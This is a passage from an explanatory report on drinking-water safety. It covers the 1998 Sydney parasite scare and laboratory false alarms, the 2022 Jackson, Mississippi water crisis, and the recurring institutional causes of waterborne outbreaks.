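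A sample taken that night at Palm Beach, in the far north of the city, showed 365 oocysts and 151 cysts per 100 litres. When the results arrived the following afternoon, the authorities extended the notice to the whole Prospect area. The chairman, Hill, had treated untested suburbs as if they had tested clear. McClellan concluded that Hill had strongly influenced the earlier decision to limit the notice, and that concern for the corporation's reputation appeared to have played a part. Hill disputed the finding about his influence.

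The notice ended on 4 August, but two more notices followed. The table shows the highest counts reported in treated water, with counts from smaller samples scaled up to 100 litres.

| Notice, 1998 | Area | Oocysts per 100 L | *Giardia* cysts per 100 L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July to 4 August | Part of the city centre, later the whole Prospect area | 3,150 | 3,952 |
| From 25 August, partly lifted from 1 September | The Prospect area, later also Sydney's western fringe | About 9,400 | About 2,300 |
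| 5 to 19 September | Most of Sydney | 750 | About 13,700 |

The highest oocyst count was roughly 700 times the highest count from Milwaukee's ice. If each oocyst had a 7% chance of causing infection, as estimated earlier for the human-adapted species, even water with 1,000 oocysts per 100 litres would have infected about half the people who drank a litre of it.

### The search for illness

NSW Health asked laboratories, doctors, pharmacies, emergency departments and nursing homes about diarrhoea. Sydney's laboratories confirmed no more than three cases of cryptosporidiosis in any week from early July to mid-September, according to *The Sydney Water Incident* (1998), a report in the state's public health bulletin. Confirmed *Giardia* infections rose from none in the week of 12 July to 27 in the week of 2 August. But laboratories were testing three times as many stool samples, and they were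 also finding more infections unrelated to the water.

The surveillance could detect a large outbreak. Between December 1997 and April 1998, laboratories in the state had confirmed 1,067 cases of cryptosporidiosis, and investigators had linked the outbreak to swimming pools.

NSW Health also surveyed households by telephone. After the first notice, 10% of people in affected areas and 11% elsewhere reported recent diarrhoea. After the second, the figures were 13% and 8%, but diarrhoea lasting more than three days, which is more typical of these parasites, was about equally common in both groups. NSW Health thought the publicity had probably led people in the affected areas to report more minor illness.

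The surveys could not rule out a small effect. They were large enough to detect a doubling of longer-lasting diarrhoea from 2% to 4%, but could have missed an increase of one percentage point, which would be 30,000 cases among three million people. Boiling cannot fully explain the lack of detected illness, because some people had probably drunk the water before the first notice, and 7% of those surveyed in affected areas kept drinking it unboiled afterwards.

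### A false alarm or real contamination?

AWT normally had the staff and equipment to test at most ten samples a week, but during the crisis it handled up to 60 a day. An auditor examined 85 tests in which staff had added a known number of parasites to water. In 62 of them, the laboratory recovered less than the 50% its own procedure required. It also did not routinely use a stain that shows whether an oocyst has anything inside, so it may have counted many empty shells, and it may have mistaken some algae for parasites.

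Later checks cast doubt on some of the counts. AWT had reported more than 260 oocysts in a sample from Cronulla, but when it and two American laboratories re-examined the water about a month later, they found between one and five. AWT replied that the stored sample had deteriorated, but this explanation is weak because most of the *Giardia* cysts, which usually decay faster, were still there. On 11 September, AWT reported parasites at six or more filtration plants at once. McClellan found this coincidence hard to believe, and tests the next day were clear.

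The figures from Prospect on 4 September are also hard to believe. AWT reported 7,600 *Giardia* cysts per 100 litres in a pipeline that fed the plant and 3,500 in the filtered water. The two samples were not of exactly the same water, but taken at face value, the counts imply that the filters removed only 54% of the cysts. The plant was otherwise working well, and the turbidity of its treated water did not exceed 0.3 NTU during the crisis. In later trials, a small version of the plant generally removed at least 99.9% of added oocysts.

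Other evidence besides AWT's counts supports real contamination. Outside experts confirmed that some of AWT's slides contained both parasites. The private operator of Prospect disputed AWT's results, but its own laboratory found similar numbers in the untreated water in September. The laboratory found none in the treated water, though some of its samples were only one litre and could easily have missed them.

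Conditions in the reservoir also explain why the counts kept rising and falling. After a long drought, two storms in August filled Warragamba Dam from 58% to 100%. Contaminated water collected near the boundary between the warm upper layer and the cold water below. Waves inside the reservoir moved this boundary up and down past the plant's intake. When Prospect drew warm water from above the boundary, almost no samples of untreated water were positive. Laboratory errors would be unlikely to follow the reservoir's temperature. Cox, Fisher and colleagues (2003), in *Sydney 1998*, similarly concluded that floodwater had crossed the reservoir and entered the plant in pulses, and that some parasites had passed through the filters. Sydney Water had expected the reservoir to provide strong protection because water stayed there for three years on average.

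Infectivity tests may partly explain the lack of illness. Researchers in Arizona fed parasites concentrated from Sydney's water to eight young mice, and none became infected. However, eight mice is a small sample, and some strains that infect people do not infect these mice. Much of the contamination probably came from old animal droppings that had built up during the drought, so many of the oocysts may have been dead.

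The evidence best fits real contamination with mostly dead or harmless organisms, which a struggling laboratory overcounted. Supporters of the false-alarm explanation are probably right that many counts were too high, but wrong if they mean that the parasites were never there. *Third Report* (McClellan, 1998) emphasised doubts about the counts. After hearing AWT's defence, McClellan concluded in the final report that AWT had identified the parasites correctly but that nobody could verify their number.

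McClellan nevertheless supported the boil-water notices. Officials had to decide with repeated high counts, no known cause and no reliable way to tell whether the oocysts could infect people. He thought the mistake was confining the warning on 29 July. He recommended an independent laboratory for public health testing, particle counters at Prospect and a turbidity standard of 0.1 NTU. He opposed spending up to $300 million on ozone treatment or $600 million on membrane filters without evidence that infectious contamination was likely to return.

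### Why most positive results can be false

A test that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms if contamination is rare. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is contaminated. The test detects 95% of contaminated samples (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of clean ones (its specificity). In 100,000 samples:

- 100 are contaminated, and the test detects 95 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the test wrongly flags 999 of them.

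Only 95 of the 1,094 positive results, about 9%, come from contaminated samples. If one sample in ten were contaminated, as might happen after a storm, 91% of the same test's positive results would be correct. The chance that a positive result is correct therefore depends on conditions at the plant.

During the crisis, AWT's laboratory tested 150 clean control samples and 150 deliberately contaminated ones. About 2% of the clean samples tested positive, and 8.6% of the contaminated ones tested negative. At those error rates, if one sample in 1,000 were contaminated, only about 4% of the laboratory's positives would be real. These results are a good reason to doubt an isolated oocyst, but they cannot explain the whole crisis, because the false positives were very small counts and Sydney had clusters of high counts after heavy rain.

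Continuous sensors have a similar problem because they take so many readings. A sensor that takes one reading a minute takes 525,600 a year. Even if only one reading in 10,000 gave a false alarm, the sensor would raise about 53 false alarms a year, or one a week. Prospect had 24 filters. With one such sensor on each, operators would get about 1,260 false alarms a year, or more than three a day.

Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays detection when water quality deteriorates gradually. It does little about large errors, such as when a bubble briefly sends a turbidity reading far above any sensible limit.

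### How plants can reduce false alarms

A persistence rule triggers an alarm only if a reading stays abnormal for a set time. If errors in successive readings were independent, requiring two bad readings in a row would cut the 53 false alarms a year to about one every 190 years, but real errors are rarely independent. A bubble may clear within a minute, while a dirty lens can distort readings for days. If 10 of the 53 alarms came from lasting faults, a five-minute rule might remove only the other 43. It would also delay the response by five minutes, during which a plant treating 100 litres a second would produce another 30,000 litres of water.

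Requiring two sensors to agree also reduces false alarms, but the plant then misses more real events. If each sensor independently detects 95% of events, both will detect only about 90%. It is better to use three sensors and respond when any two agree. Under the same assumptions, this detects more than 99% of events and still filters out most isolated errors. If all three sensors share a sample tube and it blocks, they can all be wrong together, and the benefit disappears. Staff also have to decide how close together in time the matching readings must be, and waiting for the slowest sensor delays the alarm.

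Readings from different kinds of sensor can corroborate one another. A fall in chlorine together with a rise in turbidity suggests that dirty water has used up the disinfectant, whereas a fall in chlorine alone may mean that a dosing pump has stopped. But requiring every sensor to react before an alarm sounds would be a mistake, because *Cryptosporidium* may not change the chlorine reading.

The usual way to confirm a laboratory result is to test again. In the earlier example, a second positive result raises the chance of real contamination from 9% to 90% if the two tests' errors are independent. Using the same badly cleaned equipment for both tests could make both results wrong. A second *E. coli* test also takes another day, and repeat parasite tests often take at least as long.

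Sydney's experience shows that a clear second sample does not prove the first result was wrong. When contamination arrives in pulses, both results can be correct. Utilities therefore need to retest part of the original sample, preferably at another laboratory, to check for a laboratory error, and take a new sample to check whether the contamination is still there.

### When to warn the public

Hrudey, Hrudey and Pollard argue in *Risk management for assuring safe drinking water* that public health officials should prefer false alarms to missed events, because a missed event usually causes more direct and potentially more severe harm. They contrast the Sydney incident, which others had described as a false alarm, with Walkerton, where people died after years of ignored warnings.

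Officials can be right to warn people even when the water is probably safe, because missing a real danger can do much more harm than a needless warning. Let *p* be the probability that the water is dangerous, *M* the harm from failing to warn people when it is, and *F* the harm from warning them needlessly. A warning is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a missed event is ten times as harmful as a needless warning, officials should warn people once the probability exceeds about 9%. If it is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is about 1%.

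Needless warnings do have drawbacks. Hrudey and colleagues estimate that those in Sydney cost tens of millions of dollars of public money. Boiling water can scald people, especially children and the elderly, and Sydney Water's managing director cited this risk when defending the narrower warning. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore later warnings, which Hrudey and colleagues regard as the main limit on their argument.

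Surveys in Sydney provide only weak evidence of warning fatigue. The share of people surveyed who drank unboiled tap water was 7% after the first notice, 13% after the second and 20% during the third. However, the surveys covered different groups and periods, and the last included only 119 people. More people also reported boiling their water after the second notice than after the first.

Utilities can partly avoid this problem by using different thresholds for different responses. A single doubtful reading can justify taking another sample, cleaning a sensor or closing one of several sources, because these steps are cheap and easy to reverse. A notice to three million people needs stronger evidence, though it should not have to wait for proof. On 30 July 1998, Sydney Water closed one of the pipelines from Warragamba Dam as soon as it received a high count from that pipeline. Even if the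 count was wrong, the closure did little harm, because Prospect could still draw water through another pipeline.

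## Staffing, maintenance and money: Jackson, 2022

Jackson, the capital of Mississippi, had no backup supply like Sydney's second pipeline. In August 2022 a severe flood disrupted its main treatment plant, and around 150,000 people lost running water, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *State Program Deficiencies and Inadequate EPA Oversight of State Enforcement* (2024). The plant had already lacked operators and working equipment for years, and the city's pipes probably leaked more water than they delivered.

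### How the city lost pressure

The O.B. Curtis plant opened around 1992 and could treat up to 33.6 million US gallons (127 million litres) a day from the Ross Barnett Reservoir. An older plant, J.H. Fewell, took water from the Pearl River. One side of Curtis used ordinary filters and ultraviolet light. The other side, built in 2006, passed water through membranes with pores too small for oocysts. A torn membrane lets oocysts through, so plants regularly test membranes for damage. Some of Jackson's failed the tests between 2015 and 2017. The city also left the membrane equipment exposed to the weather for nearly 14 years, which shortened the membranes' life.

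The system was struggling before the flood. In January 2022 the EPA cited the city over pumps that an electrical fire had disabled. The Reason Foundation's *Jackson's boil advisory lifted, now must address long-term water problems* reports that a boil-water notice had been in force since July. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, said that the main pumps at Curtis had recently been damaged and that the plant was running on smaller backups.

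Record rain then flooded the Pearl River, and floodwater changed the chemistry of the reservoir. After such a change, operators may have to cut production until they find chemical doses that work. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Lack of State Financial Support and Local Capacity* (2024) found that years of neglected maintenance had left the operators unable to respond properly. The plant could not supply enough water to maintain water pressure.

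Leaks forced the city to produce far more water than its customers used. Ted Henifin, the engineer whom a federal court later appointed to run the system, reports in *The Consolidated Report of Activities for the quarter ended March 31, 2026* that in October 2023, after months of repairs, the pipes were still losing more than 65% of the water, or about 35 million gallons a day. That left less than 19 million gallons a day for customers. Curtis alone could have supplied nearly twice that amount, but because of the leaks, the two plants together had to produce about 50 million gallons a day.

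The city declared an emergency on 29 August, and the governor and the president did so the next day. Soldiers handed out bottled water, and crews installed a rented pump at Curtis. Pressure returned on 6 September, and the boil-water notice ended on 15 September. A freeze cut the pressure again that December.

### Why low pressure can contaminate water

A cracked pipe under pressure leaks outwards, which wastes water but keeps dirt out. If the pressure inside falls below that of the water in the surrounding soil, dirty water flows in through the cracks. Low pressure can also let water flow back into the pipe from a customer's hose or tank.

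High ground is most at risk when pressure falls. Each pound per square inch (psi) supports a column of water about 0.7 metres tall, so ignoring friction, 90 psi at a plant can push water about 63 metres uphill, but 40 psi can push it only 28 metres. At 40 psi, a main 35 metres above the plant would start to drain and could suck in muddy water, as the damaged valve at Brixham did. The plant's chlorine analyser would still give normal readings, so operators need pressure sensors across the network to find the problem.

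Utilities tell people to boil their water after a loss of pressure, without waiting for test results. Jackson issued about 1,570 boil-water notices between 2014 and 2022. The EPA Office of Inspector General warned that bacteria and parasites could have entered the pipes but did not estimate how many people fell ill. Jackson is therefore better evidence of repeated exposure to a hazard than of an outbreak.

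### Too few operators and too little maintenance

State rules required a certified operator on site whenever a plant like Curtis was running. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four 40-hour jobs. Curtis's operators often worked more than 12 hours a day, seven days a week, so two people could be doing the work of four. Even so, the plant sometimes ran without a certified operator. The city paid less than the market rate, and few of its operators knew how to run the membranes (EPA Office of Inspector General).

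Maintenance was even worse. The maintenance manager, often the only person assigned to the job, put off routine work and failed to keep new staff, so operators had to do repairs too. Auditors photographed pipes patched with duct tape. Operators felt unable to report problems outside their chain of command, and the plant's managers did not promptly tell city leaders about them.

Poor maintenance also ruined new equipment. In 2014, the same year as Flint, Jackson changed the water source for part of the city to save money, without doing the required corrosion study. Lead reached 28.6 ppb in the official results the following summer, but the state took about six months to tell the city. Jackson later spent $2.7 million on equipment to control corrosion with soda ash, an alkaline powder. Moisture hardened the powder, and staff did not regularly do the extra maintenance this required. The city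 eventually trucked in liquid chemicals instead.

The pipes were also in poor condition. From 2017 to 2021 the city recorded 7,321 breaks, an annual average of 55 per 100 miles of pipe, compared with an industry benchmark of no more than 15. One main had been leaking four to five million gallons a day since 2016, equal to about a quarter of what all the customers used. In February 2021 freezing weather burst pipes and left tens of thousands of customers without safe water for several weeks.

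### What the state and the EPA missed

In November 2019 the state health department inspected Jackson's system and recorded one significant deficiency. It inspected again 75 days later, alongside an EPA team, and recorded 18. The system can't have deteriorated that much in that time. State inspectors had been noting the staffing shortage since 2015 but had not classed it as a significant deficiency.

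The EPA relied on a database that the state filled in. The state failed to enter several violations from 2016 and 2017 on time, so Jackson scored zero under the EPA's formula and did not become an enforcement priority until late 2018. In 2019 the EPA called the state's system for rating utilities a "model".

EPA inspectors came in February 2020 mainly to check lead records, but they widened the inspection once they saw the plants. They found disinfection problems at the Fewell plant, and failures in operations, maintenance and monitoring that may have let turbidity exceed the limits at the Curtis plant. The EPA issued an emergency order in March. Jackson missed deadlines and took about six months to sign a longer-term agreement. The federal government did not sue until November 2022, 32 months after the order. The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency could have acted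 sooner, which seems right because the EPA had quickly recognised that Jackson lacked the expertise and resources to comply.

### Money and race

Faulty meters kept the city from sending reliable bills. Jackson won a settlement of about $90 million from the contractor, but this did not cover the debt for buying and installing the meters. Between 2016 and 2021, the state awarded Jackson three loans totalling $51.7 million from a fund that federal law bars states from using for operation and maintenance. Jackson could therefore borrow from the fund to buy a soda ash system, but not to pay the staff to maintain it.

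The loan terms also gave little help to a large, poor city. Jackson's low incomes qualified it for a subsidy of up to 25% of each loan, but the state capped the subsidy at $500,000. For the 2021 loan of $28 million, 25% would have been about $7 million.

Willson (2024) reported in *EPA watchdog lays out blame in Jackson, Miss., water crisis* that the crisis in Jackson, a majority-Black city, raised concerns about institutional racism. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the EPA had for years ignored Mississippi's diversion of federal money away from Jackson (Grist). But in 2024 the EPA determined that two state agencies had not discriminated against the city in providing water funds (Our Tupelo).

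Jackson received about a fifth of the loan programme's money between 2015 and 2022, with only about a twentieth of the state's population, so the state does not appear to have excluded it. However, the city could not bill its customers properly, which made it hard to repay loans. A cap applied equally to every town could still leave Jackson without funding it could afford, so the EPA's finding doesn't settle whether the funding was fair.

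### JXN Water

The court appointed Henifin in November 2022, and he set up JXN Water to run the system. Congress provided $600 million. Henifin hired Jacobs, an engineering company, to deal with the shortage of operators. Its current contract to run the plants lasts until 2034. Henifin told the Mississippi Free Press that other companies knew too little about the plants' costs to bid.

| | Earlier figure | January–March 2026 |
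|---|---|---|
| Average operating pressure | Over 90 psi (December 2022) | About 78 psi |
| Water produced per day | 50 million gallons (early 2023) | 37 million gallons |
| Share of water lost | Over 65% (October 2023) | About 50% |
| Customer payments per month | $3.9 million (late 2023) | $7.0 million |
| Payments as a share of billing | 60% (late 2023) | 86% |

The lower operating pressure is an improvement, because crews found and opened closed valves, and customers in South Jackson now get normal pressure even though the plants pump at a lower one. Henifin is reporting on his own performance, but he files these figures with a federal court, and residents would notice if the pressure were still failing.

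Boil-water notices are a less useful measure of progress. JXN Water issued 128 in those three months, a faster rate than before the collapse, but none covered the whole city. Each affected about 36 connections on average, and most were issued because crews had shut off pipes to repair them.

JXN Water raised some of the extra revenue by cutting off customers who did not pay, which it did 7,961 times in 2025. Revenue still did not cover operating costs and debt. At the end of March 2026 the utility had no cash reserves and owed two contractors about $27 million. Congress had reallocated $54 million to help with the utility's costs, but the EPA had not yet released the money.

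### Who should run the system

Henifin argues that his team stepped into a "management and operational void" (Henifin) and that the utility needs higher rates to survive. A judge approved a 12% rate increase in February 2026. In a statement published by the Jackson Advocate, the city objected to "endless increases with no transparency" and said that residents had not caused the crisis. The judge is overseeing a forensic audit of the utility.

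The city council voted in October 2025 to ask for local control. Ashby Foote, the only member to vote against, thought JXN Water was doing a good job (Mississippi Free Press). Danyelle Holmes, a community organiser, has long opposed giving Henifin sole authority (Mississippi Free Press). Flint's experience under emergency managers gives her objection some support. But Jackson's elected leaders had let the plants decay, and any new operator will face the same gap between revenue and costs.

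In 2026 the state passed a law to hand the system to a nine-member authority, with only three members appointed directly by Jackson's mayor (Magnolia Tribune). A judge halted the law in June, and by September Henifin was proposing that the city sell its water and sewer systems (Rozier, 2026, *Receiver in charge of turning around Jackson's water system*). In October, Henifin's transition plan recommended a public authority (Howell, 2026, *JXN Water releases water system transition plan*). Some residents had also reported brown or yellow tap water in July, which JXN Water blamed on manganese, a natural mineral (Smith, 2026, *JXN Water addresses discolored water concerns*).

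### What automation could and could not do

Automatic control could not have reopened Jackson's closed valves, because workers had to find them and open them by hand. A controller that responded to low pressure in South Jackson by pumping harder would have pushed more water out through the leaks. Flow through a fixed hole rises with the square root of the pressure, so raising the pressure from 78 to 90 psi would increase leakage by about 7%, and by more if the cracks widened.

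Automatic dosing would have faced similar problems. A controller could have calculated the right amount of soda ash, but it could not have fed hardened powder into the water. It would also have needed accurate instruments and reliable power, but state inspectors had found missing or broken equipment and a system that could not supply water during a power cut.

Still, automation could help a plant that cannot recruit enough operators. It can make routine adjustments overnight and let one skilled operator watch several sites remotely, which would have relieved staff working 84-hour weeks. JXN Water is replacing its SCADA system, partly to reduce visits to check equipment, and is spending $68 million on automated, flow-paced chemical dosing at Curtis. In April 2026 it expected to finish these projects in December 2026 and August 2027, and its backup power project in October 2027.

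Automation replaces some of the operators' work but adds work for technicians and electricians, and Jackson was even shorter of maintenance staff than of operators. Even if automated, the plant would need people able to take over in a flood, when the usual settings no longer work. These staffing needs will matter more if JXN Water closes Fewell in mid-2028, as planned, because most of the city would then depend on Curtis. The closure should save $5 million to $7 million a year.

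## Causes that recur across outbreaks in rich countries

Inspectors had noted Jackson's shortage of operators for seven years before the flood. Outbreaks elsewhere have also often followed weaknesses that someone had already noticed. Steve and Elizabeth Hrudey documented this in a 2004 book of more than 70 case studies from 15 rich countries. Other researchers have since used the book to classify the mistakes people made.

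### The Hrudeys' case collection

The Hrudeys searched 30 years of English-language literature, followed up the references, and kept papers that discussed a specific outbreak and described what had failed. They did not try to cover every outbreak, and the papers varied greatly in detail.

The recurring causes were sewage or animal droppings in the source water, often after heavy rain or a thaw; weak or missing disinfection; failed filters; and dirty water entering the pipes. Some outbreaks also followed a change in the treatment process, and many suppliers knew little about the hazards near their source. Each of the fatal outbreaks had more than one cause, and the underlying weakness had often existed for years or decades.

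Six of the outbreaks killed people, including those at Milwaukee and Walkerton. In Drumheller, Alberta, in 1983, a pump failure spilled raw sewage upstream of the drinking water intake. The same municipality ran the sewage station and the waterworks, but nobody warned the waterworks, which was filtering without coagulant for the winter. In Cabool, Missouri, in 1989–90, sewage probably entered the pipes while workers repaired mains that had burst in the cold. In Gideon, Missouri, birds had probably fouled a storage tank, and in 1993 the town drew the contaminated water into the supply when it flushed its mains because of complaints about the water. At a county fair in New York State in 1999, vendors used unchlorinated water from a shallow well 11 metres from a septic seepage pit.

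Hrudey and colleagues consider all six preventable in hindsight. Some of the hazards were easy to foresee. At Drumheller, for example, sewage often overflowed during storms. In other cases, the lesson had already been published. New York's report on the fair came out less than two months before the Walkerton outbreak. Orangeville, an hour's drive from Walkerton, had an outbreak in 1985 after farm runoff contaminated its shallow wells. A 1991 paper about that outbreak warned that manure could overwhelm a fixed dose of chlorine, as later happened at Walkerton.

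This is good evidence that known measures could have stopped these outbreaks, but weaker evidence that the people running the supplies could have foreseen them. Walkerton's operators were poorly trained and unlikely to read a public health journal. The well at the fair had never failed a test, although staff tested it only intermittently. Regulators deserve the criticism more, because their job includes learning from other towns' outbreaks.

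### Nine failures compared

| Case | Trigger | Earliest warning | Why it had little effect | Institutional cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelford, 1988 | Delivery into the wrong tank | Sharp fall in pH | Staff blamed the lime equipment | Unstaffed site with unlabelled tanks |
| Milwaukee, 1993 | Snowmelt and storms, soon after a change of coagulant | Turbidity above its ten-year range | The water met the legal limit | Lax standard, and little contact with health officials |
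| Walkerton, 2000 | Heavy rain near a manured field | Faecal bacteria in the new well, 1978 | The ministry set no binding conditions | No programme for reviewing old wells |
| North Battleford, 2001 | Badly timed repair | Poor settling after the restart | Staff did not recognise the *Cryptosporidium* risk | Intake downstream of the sewage plant |
| Galway, 2007 | None identified | Consultants' findings, 1998 | Adequate treatment did not follow, for disputed reasons | A plant rated very high risk stayed in use |
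| Flint, 2014–15 | Switch to river water | Plant manager's objection, eight days earlier | The regulator asked only for later tests | Emergency managers held elected officials' powers |
| Havelock North, 2016 | Heavy rain near grazing sheep | Similar outbreak, 1998 | Later managers did not know about it | Two councils that barely worked together |
| Jackson, 2022 | Flood | Inspectors' notes on staffing, 2015 | The state did not class the shortage as significant | Too little revenue, and weak enforcement |
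| Brixham, 2024 | Damaged air valve | Report on a similar valve, 2017 | The company never carried out its inspection policy | Poor governance, according to the judge |

In six of the nine cases, somebody had a warning before the failure began. The warning time ranged from eight days at Flint to 22 years at Walkerton. Most of these warnings were reports, inspections or objections rather than instrument readings. The organisations that received them forgot them, lacked the power to act or had other priorities.

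Seven of the nine failures followed a sudden change in the weather or in how the plant operated. *Water-borne Disease Outbreaks in Canadian Small Drinking Water Systems* (Moffatt and Struck, 2011) lists six themes from the Hrudeys' book, one of which is that trouble usually follows change, so operators should treat any change as a warning.

### Active and latent errors

*A role for human reliability analysis (HRA) in preventing drinking water incidents* (Wu, Hrudey and colleagues, 2009) classified the causes of 62 outbreaks from the Hrudeys' collection, using the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active and latent errors. An active error, such as ignoring an alarm, is usually made by a front-line operator and has consequences that appear quickly. A latent error, such as a design fault or poor training, may do no harm until it combines with another error or an unusual event.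 Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, and said that an accident happens when the holes line up.

Wu and colleagues attribute 38% of the causes to active errors, 36% to latent errors and 3% to consumers and regulators. The rest were physical, such as broken equipment, infected animals or extreme weather. Nearly half of the 65 active errors involved warnings, which people failed to recognise in 11 cases and failed to act on adequately in 19. Another 16 were mistaken beliefs that the system was secure.

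The counts are slightly inconsistent. The text gives 65 active errors but the summary table gives 66, and the detailed list has 61 cases, not 62. These differences hardly affect the percentages.

How the researchers classified the errors matters more. In Finland, they call missing disinfection an active error at Noormarkku but a latent one at Asikkala. They treat failure to investigate an alarm as active at Eagle-Vail, Colorado, but latent at a conference centre near Stockholm. A false belief that a supply is secure is also arguably latent, since people may hold it for years. At Havelock North, for example, the team assessing the risks had overestimated the supply's security, according to *When the implementation of water safety plans fail*. Counting the 16 such beliefs as latent would change the shares to about 29% active and 46% latent.

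Wu and colleagues accept that all three main types of active error can be traced to the organisation, so the 38% is a poor estimate of how much operators are to blame or how many outbreaks better operators would have prevented. The case list does support the broader conclusion that human error is common in these outbreaks, since it gives at least one error for 59 of the 61.

### From contamination to recovery

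A plane crash is over in moments, but contaminated water can keep reaching people for weeks, so later mistakes add to the harm. Wu and colleagues divide an incident into stages:

1. **Contamination:** something such as a storm or a bad repair lets a hazard into the water.
2. **Sensing:** an instrument, a laboratory test or a customer detects something abnormal.
3. **Alarm:** somebody passes on a warning.
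4. **Recognition:** the people responsible take the warning seriously and act.
5. **Investigation and recovery:** staff find the cause and make the supply safe again.

An incident can skip stages or stall at one of them. In Naas, Ireland, in 1991, a customer noticed a foul smell in the water but did not report it. Wu and colleagues therefore add a slice for consumers and regulators to Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each slice is a layer of defence, and suggest that this slice may be the weakest.

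Tang, Wu and colleagues, in *Resilience to evolving drinking water contamination risks*, later sorted the errors in 40 incidents by stage. Of these incidents, 33 came from the Hrudeys' work and four were in China. Their summary table assigns 73 errors to contamination, 44 to sensing, 21 to warning, 4 to recognition and 26 to inspection and recovery.

Taken literally, the count of four suggests that people rarely ignore warnings, which contradicts the 2009 study. But the two studies put the same mistakes in different stages, even though Wu, Hrudey and Simon Pollard worked on both. The ignored alarm at Eagle-Vail is under recognition in the first study and in the warning stage in the second. The failure of staff at Warrington, England, to investigate abnormal turbidity readings is a recognition error in the first and a sensing error in the second. The large number of errors in the contamination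 stage is more convincing, because faults in design, maintenance and operation clearly come before any alarm.

### Has the pattern changed?

Outbreaks of gut infection still have much the same causes. In *Common themes contributing to recent drinking water disease outbreaks in affluent nations*, Hrudey and Hrudey (2019) count 24 outbreaks reported in the scientific literature since Walkerton and call them all "eminently preventable". The themes they identify include complacency, ignorance, failure to learn and "chemophobia", an exaggerated fear of chemicals. According to Scientia's *Understanding and improving the provision of safe drinking water*, people often oppose disinfection because they worry about its by-products, although microbes caused the recent fatal outbreaks. *Safe drinking water and waterborne outbreaks* (2017), a review covering 2000 to 2014, found that heavy rain was a main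 cause of groundwater contamination and that faulty disinfection equipment was the main problem at treatment plants.

More recent evidence from Europe shows the same weaknesses. *Association between heavy rainfall and flooding events and infectious diseases in Europe* (Rise, Aguirre-Beltran and colleagues, 2026) describes an outbreak of 1,573 *Campylobacter* cases in Norway in 2019. Investigators suspected that heavy rain after a dry spell had carried contamination through cracks in a mountain reservoir. The paper also reports two Danish outbreaks in which rain forced sewage back into drinking water reservoirs.

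The biggest change is in American surveillance, where *Legionella* now causes most of the reported outbreaks. Kunz, Lawinger and colleagues, in *Surveillance of Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water*, analysed 214 outbreaks that 28 states reported for 2015–2020:

| | Outbreaks | Illnesses | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Legionella* | 184 | 786 | 544 | 86 |
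| Gut infections | 24 | 1,299 | 10 | 0 |
| All outbreaks, including other causes | 214 | 2,140 | 563 | 88 |

Gut infections caused most of the illnesses, but 693 of them came from one outbreak at an amusement park whose well was badly built, overpumped and poorly disinfected. Wells supplied the water in 13 of the 14 gut-infection outbreaks with a known source. Contributing factors included a lack of disinfection, cracked rock and heavy rain, which also contributed to the Walkerton outbreak.

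*Legionella* is a different problem because it grows mainly in building plumbing. More than half of all the outbreaks were in hospitals, care homes and similar places. Investigators most often blamed conditions inside the building, such as warm water, low chlorine and ageing parts. Kunz and colleagues point out that most investigations begin with cases in a particular building. This makes it harder to tell whether the mains contributed, as they may have at Flint.

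The figures are less reliable as evidence of a trend. The annual count of *Legionella* outbreaks rose from 14 in 2015 to 31 in 2016, but was only 33 in 2019. For 2021, CDC's *2021 Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Annual Surveillance Report* lists 52 waterborne outbreaks, 32 of them from recreational water such as pools and lakes. That leaves at most 20 from drinking water, compared with an average of 36 a year in 2015–2020. The apparent fall may be due more to reduced reporting during the pandemic than to safer water, since reporting is voluntary and depends on health departments' capacity.

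Small supplies account for many outbreaks. Moffatt and Struck report a survey in which Canadian health officials recalled 48 events between 1993 and 2008. Of the 44 events where the size of the population served was known, 33 (75%) were in systems serving 5,000 people or fewer. But nobody has an accurate count of Canada's small systems, so the survey does not show that a small system is riskier than a large one.

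The same survey recorded 37 events in 1993–2000 but only nine in 2001–2007. Some of this decline is probably real, because officials would be more likely to forget older events, which would make the earlier count too low. Better treatment after Walkerton could explain the decline, though Canadians were also drinking more bottled water.

### Missing cases and hindsight

Researchers can study only the outbreaks that somebody noticed, investigated and wrote about. Quebec reports a large share of Canada's outbreaks mainly because it looks for them more carefully. Moffatt and Struck discuss a second Canadian dataset, in which investigators classed 60% of suspected outbreaks in public systems as definitely waterborne, but only 20% of those in semi-public systems such as campgrounds. A small outbreak may make too few people ill for anyone to prove the cause. Tang and colleagues narrowed the sample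 further, choosing 40 well-known incidents from more than 100 and dropping those without enough detail.

Collections of outbreaks also leave out plants that had the same faults but made nobody noticeably ill. Staff in other towns may have invented chlorine readings, as Walkerton's did, without consequences. Researchers who study only outbreaks can therefore show that a fault is common among them, but not how often it leads to one.

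Suppose heavy rain falls in one week in 20, and a utility has one outbreak a century, with an even chance that it follows heavy rain. A century has about 260 weeks of heavy rain, so only one in 520 leads to an outbreak, though the risk is still 19 times as high as in other weeks. An operator who assumes that a storm will do no harm will nearly always be right, which helps to explain why complacency is so common.

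Good treatment can weaken the link between rain and illness. *Heavy weather events, water quality and gastroenteritis in Norway* found that heavy rain worsened the quality of untreated water but had no clear effect on treated water, and did not increase doctor visits for gut infections. The study concludes that larger waterworks can cope with today's storms, but notes that small ones have had fewer inspections and looser treatment requirements. Its result is compatible with the 2019 outbreak, because the effect of one cracked reservoir may not show up in an average across many supplies.

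British water companies' reports of *Cryptosporidium* events include some that made nobody ill, so they provide some of the missing evidence on near misses. The main causes were weak treatment, faulty equipment and poor procedures. These resemble the causes in the Hrudeys' cases, which suggests that the Hrudeys' collection is not badly misleading about what goes wrong.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. Milwaukee's turbidity readings of late March 1993 are easy to recognize as a warning now that we know an outbreak followed, but at the time they were within the legal limit and bacterial tests were clear. Hrudey and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is usually unclear while an outbreak is developing. They recommend documenting close calls and using them to train staff. These records would be more useful if they also included false alarms, because staff could then learn how often each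 kind of warning had preceded a real problem.

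## Multiple barriers and water safety plans

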